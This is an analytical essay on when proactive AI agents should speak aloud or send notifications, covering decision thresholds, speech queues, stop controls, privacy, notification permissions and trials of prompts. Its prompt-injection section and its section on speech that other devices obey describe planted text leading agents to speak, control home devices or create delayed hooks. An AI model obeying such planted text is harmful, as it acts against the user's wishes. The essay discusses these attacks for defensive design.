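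Another common remedy is to wait for several alarms in a row before acting. If errors were independent, three false alarms in a row would happen only about once in 8,000 tries. In practice, a loose electrode can spoil every reading for ten minutes, so the improvement is smaller.

The same problem appears in real data. *VitalAgent* (Zhu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that watches for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, on 90.2 hours of existing recordings from 69 people. The recordings were divided into 32,475 ten-second windows, of which only 1,787 (5.5%) contained the condition. The best detector recognised 99.8% of the windows with atrial fibrillation and 86.6% of those without, which implies that only about 30% of the windows it flagged contained the condition. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the paper also counts a missing prediction as an error.

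### When acting is worth the risk

Whether 25% is good enough depends on what the agent wants to do. Let p be the probability that the action is right, B the benefit of a right action and C the cost of a wrong one, both compared with staying silent. The average gain from acting is:

p × B − (1 − p) × C

Staying silent gains nothing, so the agent should act only if this number is above zero. Rearranged, the condition is:

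p > C / (B + C)

When p is 25%, the agent should act only if the benefit of a right action is more than three times the harm of a wrong one. A small message on the screen may meet this condition. If its harm when wrong is 1 and its benefit when right is 4, the threshold for p is 20%. Speaking the same message in a meeting might raise the harm to 6 and the threshold to 60%, so the agent should stay silent.

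The rule comes from Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). Horvitz's test system, LookOut, read each email as the user opened it and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It had learned from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. Horvitz assigned a value to each of four outcomes, depending on whether the system acted and whether the user wanted it to. B and C are differences between those values.

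The threshold also changes with the situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is deeply focused on something else, so the system should then require a higher probability before acting. This partly supports the silence rule in the Hermes Agent skill. Deep focus raises C but doesn't make it infinite, so the system should still alert the user to a problem that is likely and serious enough.

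In practice, the numbers are hard to find, because nobody knows exactly how much harm it does to interrupt someone's train of thought. LookOut let users enter their own values or set the probability thresholds directly. The second option is probably more realistic for most people.

*PRISM* (2026), a proposal for proactive agents, refines the rule by separating two probabilities: that the user needs help, and that they would accept it. Its cost of silence applies only when help is both needed and welcome. The condition for acting becomes:

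p(accept) > C / (C + p(need) × M)

Here C is the harm from a false alarm and M the harm from missing a chance to help. If M is four times C and the user certainly needs help, the agent should act when the chance that the user will accept it is above 20%. If there is only a 25% chance that the user needs help, the threshold rises to 50%. This fits a common case in health advice, where someone may happily accept a breathing exercise that they don't need. The experiments in *PRISM* used existing datasets and no human subjects, so they can't show whether people prefer an agent that follows this rule.

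### Asking as a third option

The agent can also ask whether the user wants help. LookOut stayed silent when the probability that the user wanted help was low, asked when it was medium and acted when it was high. If the user didn't answer its question, it waited, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It waited longer when the probability was higher.

A simplified calculation gives the two boundaries. Suppose a question always harms the user by q and the answer is always correct. Asking then gains p × B − q on average. Asking is better than silence when p is above q / B, and acting without asking is better than asking when p is above 1 − q / C.

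If B and C are both 5 and asking a question has a penalty of 1, the agent should stay silent when its chance of being right is below 20%, ask between 20% and 80%, and act above 80%. If it could not ask, it should stay silent up to 50%. The drowsiness alarm has a 25% chance of being right, so it justifies a question but not an action.

Asking first works well for a guided protocol, because the question takes seconds and the protocol takes minutes. It works badly for a single spoken sentence, because "May I tell you something about your focus?" interrupts the user almost as much as the sentence itself. If q rises to 4 in the example, asking is not the best choice at any probability. A silent question on the screen would interrupt less, though the user may not see it.

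People's reactions to recent agents also suggest that questions burden users. Participants in Yang and colleagues' study disliked agents that asked whether they needed help and preferred concrete information, such as when the next train would arrive.

*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) proposes a framework in which an agent can stay silent, ask, assist or act when nobody has requested an action. LookOut, an earlier system, could also do something between asking and acting. When it couldn't work out the exact day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. An agent with a loudspeaker could similarly show a short note on the screen and speak only if the user taps it.

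### What tests of proactive agents found

Yang and colleagues built ProAgent, which runs on smart glasses and a phone. It uses location, movement, sound and video to decide whether to help, for example by showing bus times as the user approaches a stop. To test it, 20 volunteers recorded 92 hours of daily life in five cities, then watched their own videos and marked the periods when help would have been welcome. These lasted 2.8 minutes on average, so the agent had some room for error in its timing.

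ProAgent's decisions about when to help were up to 27.7% more accurate than those of five other designs. It made up to 20.5% fewer false detections and missed up to 9.2% fewer chances to help. These maximum figures come from the comparison with the weakest alternative.

ProAgent uses two simple filters to reduce the number of messages it shows. The first checks whether the view from the glasses has stayed steady, because someone who looks at a product for a while is more likely to be interested than someone who walks past it. The second blocks a message that is too similar to a recent one. Without these filters, ProAgent showed almost twice as many messages, but its overall score for detecting needs barely changed.

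Moving from a model with 7 billion parameters to one with 32 billion made less difference, improving timing accuracy by only 1.1%. Both models are small by current standards, so a frontier model might do better. But some mistakes came from missing information that no model could work out from a video. One user wanted price comparisons for electronics but not for cheap groceries, and had to tell the agent so.

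The same 20 volunteers then rated the agent's messages. More than 85% found the timing appropriate, 75% did not find the messages intrusive, and the rest were neutral on both questions. These are good results, but the volunteers rated messages generated from their recordings rather than during a real conversation. They were also young (24.3 on average), and all were students or researchers.

The heart-rhythm study gives a less encouraging picture. Zhu and colleagues set their agent to send an alert after three positive windows in a row, and compared four versions on 47 episodes of atrial fibrillation:

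| Version | Episodes without an alert | False alerts per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Simple heart-rate rule | 23 of 47 | 4.1 |
| Trained detector | 35 of 47 | 0.2 |
| Detector and rule combined | 35 of 47 | 3.4 |
| Detector, rule and language model | 32 of 47 | 3.9 |

The version with the fewest false alerts missed three quarters of the episodes, although its detector recognised nearly all the affected windows. It found three positive windows in a row in 33 of the 47 episodes but sent an alert in only 12. Suppressing repeated alerts probably explains much of this gap.

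The language model judged how urgent each case was. It could let through an alert that the system would otherwise have suppressed as a repeat, but it couldn't block one that met the fixed criteria. With the model, the agent caught three more episodes but raised roughly 40 more false alerts over the whole dataset. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the model brought no clear net benefit. They tested only DeepSeek-V4 Flash, and a different model, or one that could block alerts, might have done better.

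Under the rule for acting, accepting about 14 extra false alerts for each extra episode caught is worthwhile only if the benefit of catching an episode is more than 14 times the harm of a false alert. That may well be true for a serious heart condition, but it almost certainly isn't for a drop in focus.

### Prompt injection as a trigger

All these calculations depend on the evidence being genuine. In a prompt injection, an outsider writes the evidence. A model that mistakes the planted text for a request from the user will treat the action as wanted, however unlikely it is that the user wants it.

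*Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) tested this on assistants that run on Google's Gemini models. Planted text led the assistants to produce unwanted speech and operate home devices. The study rates almost all its attacks as "very likely" because they need only ordinary equipment and less than a day of preparation, and rely on things users do often.

This trigger is hard to spot because the user has often asked for something else. A harness that allows speech whenever the user has recently sent a message would also allow speech triggered by a planted instruction. To block that speech, the harness would have to check whether the action fits the user's request.

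NeuroLoop reads outside text, including web pages and calendar entries, and its model can create hooks. If planted text led the model to create a hook, that hook could fire days later, and the log would show an ordinary sensor trigger. Developers could make this easier to trace by recording what the model had read when it created each hook.

*Proactive Service Agents* offers a partial answer. The agent first removes every action that the user hasn't permitted or that has too high a probability of severe harm, and only then compares the benefits of the rest. A large benefit therefore can't make up for a lack of permission. Planted text can make an action look extremely useful, but it can't add that action to the permitted list, as long as the list is stored where the model can't change it. However, if the user has given a standing permission for all speech, the permission check won't stop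 the agent from speaking a planted sentence.

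## Speech output and its effects on listeners and devices

Once a harness allows a speech call, the text goes to a speech engine, which turns it into sound. The engine controls when the sentence plays and what happens to any speech already waiting. Other settings control how loud it is and which rooms it plays in. These details affect how much harm a badly chosen sentence can do and how easily a listener can stop it.

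### Queues and completion reports

Speech takes much longer to play than to request. At 150 words a minute, a 30-word message lasts 12 seconds, but an agent can send five of them almost at once. Speech engines therefore keep a queue. According to *TextToSpeech*, Android Developers' reference page for speech on Android phones, an app can add a sentence to the end of the queue or use it to replace everything that app has waiting.

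Queueing spoken messages and replacing old ones with new ones can both go wrong. If five 12-second messages queue up, the last one starts 48 seconds late, which is too late for "the milk is about to boil over". If new messages replace old ones, "the washing is done" can erase "there is water on the cellar floor". The harness has to account for how urgent each message is and how long it stays true, because neither mode does this.

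Android's `speak` function returns as soon as it has queued the text, possibly before the engine has started on it. NeuroSkill's `say` also returns early, but Android lets the app give each sentence an identifier and receive reports about it later. Unlike a call that waits, such as `speak_and_wait` in *TTS Voice Mode*, this lets the agent continue working while the harness tracks each sentence.

Android reports a sentence as complete once its audio has gone to the system's mixer, though the hardware may still be playing it. Android also sends a message when the speech engine has processed all the queued text, which can happen before any sound has started. A harness that treated this message as the end of playback could start listening for an answer before the question had been spoken.

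A speech engine can also speak sentences out of order. Apple's *AVSpeechSynthesizer*, the reference page for speech on iPhones and Macs, states that the engine speaks sentences in the order it receives them. The-Wolf's post on Apple's developer forum, *AVSpeechSynthesizer executes utterances out of order*, describes a short program that should have counted from 0 to 100 but spoke the numbers in seemingly random order. An Apple engineer replied that the feature appeared to have broken in the test version of iOS 27.

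Hearing numbers out of order is harmless, but hearing "open the cover" before "switch off the power" is unsafe. A harness can keep sentences in order by sending each one only after the speech engine signals that the previous one has finished. This adds short pauses, but it also leaves less speech in the queue if the listener wants the agent to stop.

### What a stop control must do

When someone tells an agent to stop talking, the control must both halt the current sentence and clear the queue. Otherwise, the listener will still hear the rest of that sentence or the start of the next one. The stop functions on Android and Apple devices do both, as does the `cancel` function that MDN's *SpeechSynthesis* documents for web browsers.

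Apple's *AVSpeechBoundary* lets developers stop speech immediately or after the current word. At normal speaking speed, the difference is usually under half a second, so stopping immediately is the better default. Either way, the listener may hear an instruction without the condition that should have followed. An agent can reduce this risk by putting the condition first.

A good speech tool needs a way for the listener to stop all speech and a way for the agent to withdraw a single message. In a 2012 discussion about the design of speech in browsers, Gerardo Capiel argued that cancelling a particular sentence was not very useful and proposed one command that clears every sentence. Browsers now work this way. But if an agent has queued "leave now for the 8:15 train" and "your prescription is ready", and then learns that the train isn't running, it should withdraw the first message and keep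 the second.

If a person stops the speech while the model is still writing a long reply, the next sentences will refill the queue unless the harness discards them. The harness also needs to tell the model that a person stopped the speech. *Add UtteranceProgressListener#onStop callback* (Szczepaniak) describes a change to Android that notifies an app when its own stop command or another app cuts off its speech. Without this information, a harness might log the interrupted sentence as failed, and the model might repeat it to the person who had just silenced it.

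A spoken "stop" may also reach the wrong program. *Alexa versus Alexa* (Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella, 2022), a security study of Amazon's Alexa-enabled Echo speakers, found that "Alexa, stop" did not end audio that another device was streaming to the speaker over Bluetooth. If a rogue app was running, the user would have to give the command twice to end a radio stream, because the first command would only close the app.

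An app sometimes can't stop speech that it started. In *Question*, a thread on Apple's forum, a developer reports speech that continued after repeated stop commands. Someone asked in one reply whether the app had kept its reference to the speech object, which Apple requires apps to do until the speech ends. An app that loses this reference may be unable to send the stop command. The listener therefore also needs a control outside the agent's software, such as a mute switch or a volume button.

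### Volume, other sounds and the choice of loudspeaker

Speech at a volume that is comfortable at noon can wake a household at two in the morning. Home Assistant's *Play announcement*, which covers loudspeakers connected through its music system, has an optional setting that forces an announcement to play at a chosen volume from 1 to 100, even if someone has turned the loudspeaker down. This is useful for a smoke warning, but if an owner makes the volume an input of a script that the model can call, the model can choose 100 for a dinner announcement. Setting a fixed volume in the script is safer.

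Voice satellites play a warning chime by default, but the music system plays one only if the owner turns it on. An owner who moves an announcement from a satellite to a music speaker may therefore lose the chime without noticing, and the voice will start without warning.

Speech often has to share a loudspeaker with other audio. Home Assistant's *Play specified media* explains that an announcement interrupts whatever is playing, which then resumes if the player supports this. On other players, the interrupted audio doesn't resume. This is a minor annoyance with music, but it matters more if the loudspeaker was playing white noise for a sleeping baby, because one short announcement then stops the noise for hours.

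Another method is to turn down the other audio, which audio engineers call ducking. According to Apollo Automation's documentation, its CAST-1 loudspeaker lowers music by 40 decibels as soon as an announcement starts, which reduces the music's power to one ten-thousandth. The music fades back in over a second when the announcement ends. The speaker's lights turn cyan during the announcement, which helps a person across the room tell it from a fault.

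Competing speech is a more serious problem for blind users, who may rely on a screen reader to read the contents of the screen aloud. If an agent talks over the screen reader, the user may understand neither. Szczepaniak notes that TalkBack, Android's screen reader, can take over the speech queue from other apps. The screen reader should have priority, and an agent shouldn't repeat itself to try to regain the queue.

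The choice of loudspeaker determines who hears the message. Home Assistant lets an announcement target one device, a room, a whole floor or every device with a certain label, and the announcement plays on every matching device. If an owner approves a script that makes announcements upstairs and later puts a voice satellite in the upstairs guest room, the script will speak there too, even though nobody has changed or reapproved it.

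Speech output can also reach people who aren't nearby. Apple's speech engine has a setting that sends synthesized speech into an active phone call. People who can't speak could use this to talk on the phone, but if an agent had it turned on by mistake, the other person on the call would hear the user's private reminders.

### Dangerous advice in a confident voice

In December 2021, a ten-year-old girl asked Alexa for a challenge. The Texas television station NBC DFW reported that Alexa told her to plug a phone charger halfway into a wall socket and touch a penny to the exposed prongs. This could have killed her. The stunt had started appearing on TikTok and other platforms about a year earlier.

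According to East Idaho News' *Amazon’s Alexa tells 10-year-old child to touch penny to exposed plug socket*, Alexa began its answer by saying that it came from the web, and gave the site's address. This labelling was honest but did little to make the answer safe, because a child has no reason to distrust an unfamiliar website and the same voice also gives correct answers about homework and the weather.

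Speech also removes context that a screen would show. An article may describe a stunt to warn parents about it, with the danger in the headline and a photograph of a burnt socket. If an assistant reads out only the sentence with the instructions, the listener gets none of this. The listener also can't glance ahead in the answer.

Amazon told reporters that it had quickly fixed the error. Alexa had read out a passage from a web page, but many voice assistants now use language models, which usually write their own answers. Such a model may identify a stunt as dangerous and refuse to suggest it. But it can also include a bad instruction in an otherwise sensible answer, with no source to block.

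There is also less time to check the answer, because newer systems start talking before the model has finished writing. Home Assistant's *Building the AI-powered local smart home*, a blog post from September 2025, compares the two approaches on a request for a long story about a frog:

| Speech system | Delay if it waits for the full text | Delay if it starts early |
|---|---|---|
| Home Assistant's cloud service | 6.62 seconds | 0.51 seconds |
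| Piper, which runs locally | 5.31 seconds | 0.56 seconds |

The difference is especially large for a long story, and a one-sentence answer would gain much less. Still, few people would choose to wait six seconds. But when speech starts before the answer is complete, no filter can check the whole answer before the listener hears the beginning. In the penny case, a filter would have had only a harmless introduction to check when the speech began.

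A reasonable compromise is to check each sentence before it goes to the speech engine. This adds a short delay and catches any instruction that is dangerous by itself. It would miss a danger that arises only from two sentences together, such as when one names two cleaning products and the next advises mixing "both". For subjects such as medicine, electricity and chemicals, the harness could wait to check the full text and play a short sound during the wait.

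### Speech at the wrong moment

In early 2018, Echo owners reported that their speakers were laughing for no apparent reason. One user was trying to turn off some lights that kept coming back on. After the third request, the speaker stopped responding and laughed. According to NPR (2018), Amazon explained that Alexa could, in rare circumstances, mistakenly hear the phrase "Alexa, laugh".

Amazon replaced the short phrase with "Alexa, can you laugh?", which other speech is less likely to resemble, and had Alexa answer "Sure, I can laugh" before laughing. Bloomberg's *Amazon Says It Has Fixed Randomly Laughing Alexa Speakers* (2018) reported that the company had deployed its fix by the end of the day it confirmed the problem.

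The first change makes false triggers rarer, and the second makes the remaining ones less frightening because the listener can tell how the machine interpreted the sound. Agents could use the second idea more widely. For example, "You asked me to tell you when the parcel arrived" takes two or three seconds longer than "It's here", but it helps a listener who forgot the request or never made it.

A loudspeaker that speaks without a request may now be working as intended, whereas in 2018 it had a fault. Home Assistant's start-conversation function, for example, lets a loudspeaker ask whether to close a garage door left open. Listeners therefore can't assume that unexpected speech is an error, and an agent needs to make clear from the start why it is speaking.

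Some faults occur only in the audio. In the summer of 2026, Echo owners who asked Alexa to count through long sequences heard breathing and guttural noises between the numbers, some of which Alexa skipped or repeated. Android Authority's *Alexa no longer sounds possessed, as Amazon fixes bizarre noises* (2026) reported on 2 July that Amazon blamed its speech engine and was deploying a fix. The engine handled answers of normal length but failed on long, sequential ones. If the text was correct, a text filter would not have caught the fault. Breathing exercises also require counting aloud, so developers should listen to a whole exercise before offering it to users.

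Badly timed speech is riskier in a car. A car at 100 km/h covers about 28 metres a second, so it travels more than 130 metres during a 12-word sentence spoken at normal speed. A driver can listen and still watch the road, so this distance doesn't measure distraction, but a hazard can appear before the sentence ends.

In-car software already controls which app may speak. TomTom, the navigation company, documents a speech tool that plays a sentence only if the car's system has granted it "audio focus", or permission to use the loudspeakers, and interrupts the sentence if it loses that permission. This can keep an agent from talking over navigation instructions. But audio focus only settles conflicts between apps, so an agent could still speak while the driver is merging onto a motorway. An agent in a car would also need to delay non-urgent messages until the car has stopped.

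### Private information within earshot

Esposito and colleagues measured how far speech from an Echo carries. They placed one in each of three homes and checked whether the people there could hear the commands it played:

| Position of the listener | Share who could hear the speech |
|---|---|
| Same room | 100% |
| 3.5 metres away, behind a wall | 100% |
| 3.5 metres away, behind a wall and a door | 66% |
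| Non-adjacent room, at least 7 metres away | 0% |

Judging by percentages elsewhere in the same field study, only about six people took part, so the exact shares mean little. Hearing a voice is also easier than making out the words. Still, the test gives good reason to doubt that speech in one room is private from people in the next. Someone in the hall may hear an agent that speaks only in the user's bedroom.

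Some agents speak regardless of who can hear them. The instructions in ClawHub's *auto-talk-tts*, an add-on for the open-source personal agent OpenClaw, require the agent to speak every message aloud and describe this as "non-negotiable". A user may have typed a question because other people were in the room, but the agent will still read the answer aloud, even if it concerns a medical result or an overdrawn account.

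Headphones would solve much of this, but people may not use them with a home speaker. Esposito and colleagues surveyed 18 Echo owners, and none had ever connected headphones to the device. The sample is small, but an agent shouldn't rely on headphones unless it can detect them.

A simple alternative is to split the message. The loudspeaker announces "you have a message from the clinic", and the details appear on the user's phone. If even the word "clinic" might reveal too much, "you have a message" is enough. Reading the phone is less convenient for someone who is cooking or can't see well, so the user should be able to ask for the full text aloud. A bystander might ask too, so the harness would need a way to recognise the user before reading out anything sensitive.

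### Speech that other devices obey

Speech from a loudspeaker can also control devices. Earlier security research had used one loudspeaker to command a nearby voice assistant. In 2022, Esposito and colleagues showed that an Echo would respond to commands played through its own loudspeaker. Using their own accounts, they turned off smart lights in 14 of 15 attempts, changed a linked calendar in 8 of 9 and completed a purchase in all 5. Some actions required a spoken "yes" as confirmation, which the same loudspeaker could play.

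Amazon rated the findings as medium severity. In March 2022, Threatpost, a security news site, reported that Amazon had patched the problem. In its own statement, Amazon described monitoring for malicious apps and a fix for apps that kept themselves open through long silences, but it didn't say that Echo devices now ignored commands in their own output.

The same weakness matters for any agent that can speak near a voice assistant. Even if the harness gives the agent no access to the heating, the agent can say "Alexa, turn off the heating" through a laptop's loudspeaker, and the assistant may obey. The agent could do this unintentionally by reading aloud an email that contains the sentence. An outsider could also write such an email deliberately, as a prompt injection.

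Esposito and colleagues suggest that assistants should ignore wake words, the names that activate them, in their own audio. This would stop an Echo from acting on commands it plays itself, but not on commands played by a laptop on the same table. They also suggest detecting whether a voice comes from a person or a loudspeaker, which would cover both cases. Recognising the owner's voice could also help, although attackers have fooled such systems with recordings and synthetic voices.

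A harness can catch some wake words by searching the text before it reaches the speech engine. The filter needs a complete list of the wake words used in the home, which can differ between Home Assistant devices, such as "okay nabu" on one and "hey jarvis" on another. It also can't check audio files, which Home Assistant's announcement function can play instead of text.

Wake words don't cover every case either. When Home Assistant's language model asks the user a question, the device listens for the answer without another wake word. If it asks whether to unlock the door and a second agent in the room says "yes", the device could take this as permission. Requiring a tap on a phone to confirm such actions would prevent another device's speech from approving them.

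## Notifications, interruption and false alerts

The operating system of the user's phone or computer controls whether and where a notification appears and whether it makes a sound. These controls limit how badly an agent can interrupt the user, but they can't check whether a message is true or worth reading.

### From the agent to the screen

Suppose an agent on a phone calls a tool to notify its user that test results have arrived. If the harness allows the call, it passes the notification's title and text to the app it runs in, which passes them to the operating system. The system checks whether the user lets this app send notifications. If so, it looks up how intrusive the message may be, checks whether Do Not Disturb is on, and displays the message accordingly.

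According to Android Developers, a notification on an Android phone appears as an icon at the top of the screen and as a fuller entry in a pull-down list, where it stays until the user or the app dismisses it. If the phone is unlocked, an important notification also pops up briefly over whatever the user is doing. Android also copies notifications to a paired watch unless the app marks them as phone-only.

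A single tool call can display "Your test results are in" on a phone lying on a table and on the user's smartwatch during a meeting. Either the app or the user can hide the text on the lock screen, and an agent that handles health data should hide it by default.

### Permission to notify

An iPhone app needs the user's permission to show alerts, play sounds or put a badge on its icon. Apple's *Asking permission to use notifications* explains that the system prompts the user only the first time an app asks, and records the answer. Apple advises developers to ask when the purpose is clear, for example after someone schedules a first task in an app that sends reminders.

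Notification permission works less well for an agent. A user who schedules a reminder knows what kind of message to expect, but the same permission also covers whatever the model writes later. If a developer adds an agent to an existing app, the agent can also use the permission that people gave when the app only sent delivery updates.

Apple's "provisional" notifications suit agents better. An app can send them without asking permission, but they go silently into the notification history, with no banner and nothing on the lock screen. Each one has buttons to keep or turn off the app's notifications, so people can decide after seeing what the agent writes. Notifications they keep stay silent until they change the settings.

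On Android 13 and later, notifications from a newly installed app are off until the user allows them. According to Android Developers' *Notification runtime permission*, when someone upgrades an older phone, the system grants this permission without asking to any app that already had a notification category, unless the user had switched off that app's notifications. Users can withdraw the permission at any time, and Android shows them how many notifications an app sends per day.

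### Interruption levels and channels

Both systems also distinguish between more and less intrusive notifications. The Apple levels come from *UNNotificationInterruptionLevel*, which also applies to Macs, and the Android levels use the names that users see.

| System | Level | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | Passive | Joins the list without lighting up the screen or making a sound |
| Apple | Active | Appears at once, lights up the screen and can make a sound |
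| Apple | Time Sensitive | As above, and can break through Focus, Apple's system for limiting interruptions |
| Apple | Critical | Appears at once and makes a sound even if the phone is muted |
| Android | Low | No sound and no icon at the top of the screen |
| Android | Medium | No sound |
| Android | High | Makes a sound |
| Android | Urgent | Makes a sound and pops up on the screen |

On Apple devices, the app sets the level separately for each notification. If a harness lets the model choose the level, the model can mark every message as Time Sensitive. On Android, the level applies to a whole channel, which is a category of notifications within an app. According to Android Developers' *Create and manage notification channels*, the developer chooses a channel's importance when creating it, and only the user can change it afterward.

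An agent's developer could use notification channels to separate messages by trigger. One channel might hold reminders the user set, another alerts based on sensor readings, and a third the model's own suggestions. A user who finds the suggestions tiresome could silence them and still get the reminders. The harness should pick the channel, because a model that can choose may file a suggestion under reminders. Fixed code should also create the channels, since an app could get around limits on one channel by adding another with a higher importance.

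Android 15 has a cooldown that makes repetitive notifications quieter and less prominent for up to two minutes when they arrive in quick succession, and Android 16 groups notifications automatically. Neither feature does much to limit steady interruptions. An agent that sends one notification every ten minutes would probably not trigger the cooldown, but it would interrupt the user 96 times in a 16-hour day.

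### Alerts that break through Do Not Disturb

Some messages should reach a person who has asked for quiet, such as a warning about dangerously low blood sugar. It is hard to allow these without letting every app mark its messages as urgent.

Apple restricts its two highest notification levels in different ways. Any suitable app can send Time Sensitive notifications, but users can stop them from interrupting (Apple's *UNNotificationInterruptionLevel.timeSensitive*), and Apple's design guidance forbids developers from using them for marketing. To send critical alerts, the highest level, developers need an entitlement, which is special permission from Apple (Apple's *UNNotificationInterruptionLevel.critical*). The system always presents these alerts, even during Do Not Disturb.

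Critical alerts do not always get through. In *Critical Alerts not delivered when Allow Notifications is disabled*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer reports that users who had blocked an app's ordinary notifications but allowed its critical alerts received neither. An Apple engineer confirmed that blocking ordinary notifications also stops critical alerts, but left open whether this is a bug. A user who blocks an agent because it sends too many suggestions may therefore also lose its emergency warnings, so developers have a safety reason, as well as courtesy, to send few ordinary messages.

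Android leaves more of the decision to the user. Its Do Not Disturb mode can block all sounds, allow only alarms, or let through the categories and callers the user has chosen. The user can also exempt a single notification channel, so a payment app could announce withdrawals but not deposits.

An Android app can exempt its own notification channels from Do Not Disturb only if it has access to the Do Not Disturb policy. Microsoft's *NotificationManager.IsNotificationPolicyAccessGranted Property*, a reference page for developers, explains that the app must request this access by sending the user to a system settings screen. A comment in e Foundation's copy of the Android source code adds that the app can exempt a channel only if the user hasn't changed that channel since its creation. The same access lets the app turn on Do Not Disturb, so someone might grant it to have an agent silence notifications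 during deep work, without realising that the agent's app can then exempt its own messages.

### What an interruption does to a person

Even a notification that nobody answers can hurt performance. In *The Attentional Cost of Receiving a Cell Phone Notification* (Stothart, Mitchum and Yehnert, 2015), students did a dull task that required steady attention. During the second half, the researchers secretly called or texted some of them. Errors rose by 28% among students who received calls, 23% among those who received texts, and 7% among those who received neither. The students weren't supposed to respond, so the sound or vibration alone seems to have distracted them.

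Interruptions can strain users without measurably harming their work. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (2008), Mark, Gudith and Klocke gave 48 people a set of emails to answer and interrupted some of the sessions by phone or instant message. Excluding the time spent on the interruptions, people finished in about 20 minutes when interrupted and about 23 when left alone, with no measurable loss of quality. But they reported more stress, frustration and time pressure when interrupted, so an agent that judged its interruptions only by the user's output would have classed them as helpful.

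*Silence Your Phones* (Kushlev, Proulx and Dunn, 2016) followed 221 students for two weeks. They spent one week with alerts on and their phones within reach, and the other with alerts off and their phones away. The students reported more inattention and restlessness in the week with alerts on. Since the position of the phone changed too, notifications may not account for the whole difference.

Sending fewer notifications can reduce interruptions, but sending none may not be best. In *Batching Smartphone Notifications Can Improve Well-Being* (2019), Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues randomly assigned 237 phone users in India to receive notifications as usual, in hourly batches, in three batches a day or not at all. After two weeks, people who received three batches a day felt more attentive, productive and in control than those who received notifications as usual. Hourly batches brought little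 benefit, and people who received no notifications felt more anxious about missing out.

Most people probably worry less about missing a message from an agent than one from a friend, so the last result may not apply to agents. The result for three batches is more useful, because an agent could deliver its suggestions at breakfast, lunch and dinner while still sending reminders and real warnings on time.

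### How to measure what one prompt causes

Checking whether people walk more after receiving a prompt is a misleading way to test whether prompts work. A good agent sends prompts when people are likely to be able to walk, so they might have walked anyway.

A micro-randomised trial solves this by leaving each prompt to chance. The software defines decision points, which are moments when it could send a prompt. At each one it checks whether the person is available, and then randomly decides whether to send the prompt. The researchers choose an outcome that they can measure soon afterwards and calculate:

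effect of a prompt = average outcome after a prompt − average outcome after no prompt

Since chance alone decides which moments fall into each group, the two groups should be similar in everything else, including weather, mood and time of day. Each person contributes many moments to both groups, so researchers can learn a lot from a few dozen people. To find out whether the effect fades, they estimate it separately for different stages of the trial, or let the estimate vary with the number of days since the start.

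*Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity* (Klasnja, Smith and colleagues, 2019) used this method to test HeartSteps, an app that encourages physical activity. The trial had 44 participants and lasted six weeks, with five decision points a day, or 210 per person. At each decision point when the participant was available, the app had a 30% chance of sending a suggestion to walk, a 30% chance of sending a suggestion to break up sitting, and a 40% chance of sending nothing. The outcome was the number of steps the participant took in the next 30 minutes.

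| Suggestion | Extra steps at the start | Extra steps on average over six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Either kind | 167 (66%) | 35 (14%) |
| Walking only | 271 (107%) | 59 (24%) |

The suggestions to interrupt sitting had no detectable effect. The average effect of both kinds of suggestion together just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The decline over time is the clearest warning for agents, because a developer who tested the app for three days would have greatly overestimated its benefit.

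Notifications don't always lose their effect over time. In *How Notifications Affect Engagement With a Behavior Change App*, Bell, Garnett and colleagues (2023) tested notifications from Drink Less, an app for people who want to reduce their drinking. For 30 days, 350 people had a 60% chance of receiving a notification at eight each evening. They were 3.5 times as likely to open the app in the following hour if they received one, and this effect didn't change significantly during the month.

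One explanation for the difference is frequency. HeartSteps could send about three suggestions a day, or 126 in total, whereas Drink Less sent about 18. The outcomes also differ, and opening an app is much easier than going for a walk. A notification could keep prompting people to open the app without changing how much they drink.

Micro-randomised trials are also limited because they measure what happens soon after each prompt. If a suggestion leads someone to take a walk at three o'clock that they had planned for four, those steps count as a gain. These trials also provide little information about people who get so tired of the prompts that they delete the app.

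An agent could use the same method on a small scale. With the user's agreement, the harness could randomly withhold four in ten of the agent's optional suggestions and record what happens each time. If the results after a month are the same with and without the suggestions, the agent should stop sending them. This would be wrong for safety warnings, because someone could be injured if a useful one were withheld.

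### Prompts written by a language model

People wrote the prompts in HeartSteps and Drink Less. A language model can write a new prompt each time and refer to the user's plans, which might slow the decline in how often users respond. Drink Less gives some reason to doubt this, because half of its notifications repeated a standard message, half came from a bank of new messages, and the two kinds had similar effects.

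In *Bloom*, Jörke, Chung and colleagues (2026) tested an iPhone app that uses a language model as an exercise coach. The model talks with users, writes weekly activity plans and composes notifications that encourage them to act or reflect. For four weeks, 54 people used either this app or a version without the language model.

People who had the language model spent more than five times as long in the app as those who didn't. They also enjoyed exercise more, believed more strongly that it benefited them, and were kinder to themselves when they missed a goal. But they showed no clear advantage in activity. Both groups became more active, and the share of people reaching the recommended 150 minutes a week doubled in both.

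The trial was too small to rule out a modest difference, and Jörke and colleagues did not design it to establish one. They argue that changes in attitude may help people stay active for longer, but a four-week trial can't show this. It also can't isolate the effect of the notifications, because the model changed the conversations and plans as well. A micro-randomised trial could isolate that effect by randomly assigning no prompt, a fixed prompt or a model-written prompt at each decision point.

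Developers shouldn't assume that model-written prompts justify more interruptions than fixed ones until such a trial has run for longer than a few weeks. Time spent in the app is an especially poor measure of success for a tool meant to get people moving.

### False and misleading notices

A notification is short, appears without warning and often gets only a glance, so people may believe a false one without checking it. The best-known case involves Apple's AI summaries, which condense several notifications into one. In December 2024, the BBC complained that a summary under its name falsely reported that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. In January 2025, before Luke Littler had played in the final of the world darts championship, another summary of BBC notifications reported that he had won the title.

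Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps later that month and italicized the remaining ones to set them apart. It brought news summaries back in iOS 26, released in September 2025. Users now choose which categories of apps to include, and Apple warns them that a summary may change the meaning of a headline.

Letting people choose categories is an improvement, because they can turn off summaries of news and keep those of group chats. The warning is weaker, because users read it while setting up the phone, and a false headline may arrive months later and look like any other. Italics are also limited, because they show that a text is a summary but not whether it is wrong.

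The errors arose after the BBC had sent its notifications and before readers saw them. An agent's notifications could be altered in the same way. If an agent sends "Don't take the second tablet until the pharmacist calls" and the phone combines it with two other messages in a summary, the user may see a different instruction. The agent's log would still contain the correct text, so neither the harness nor the model could detect the error.

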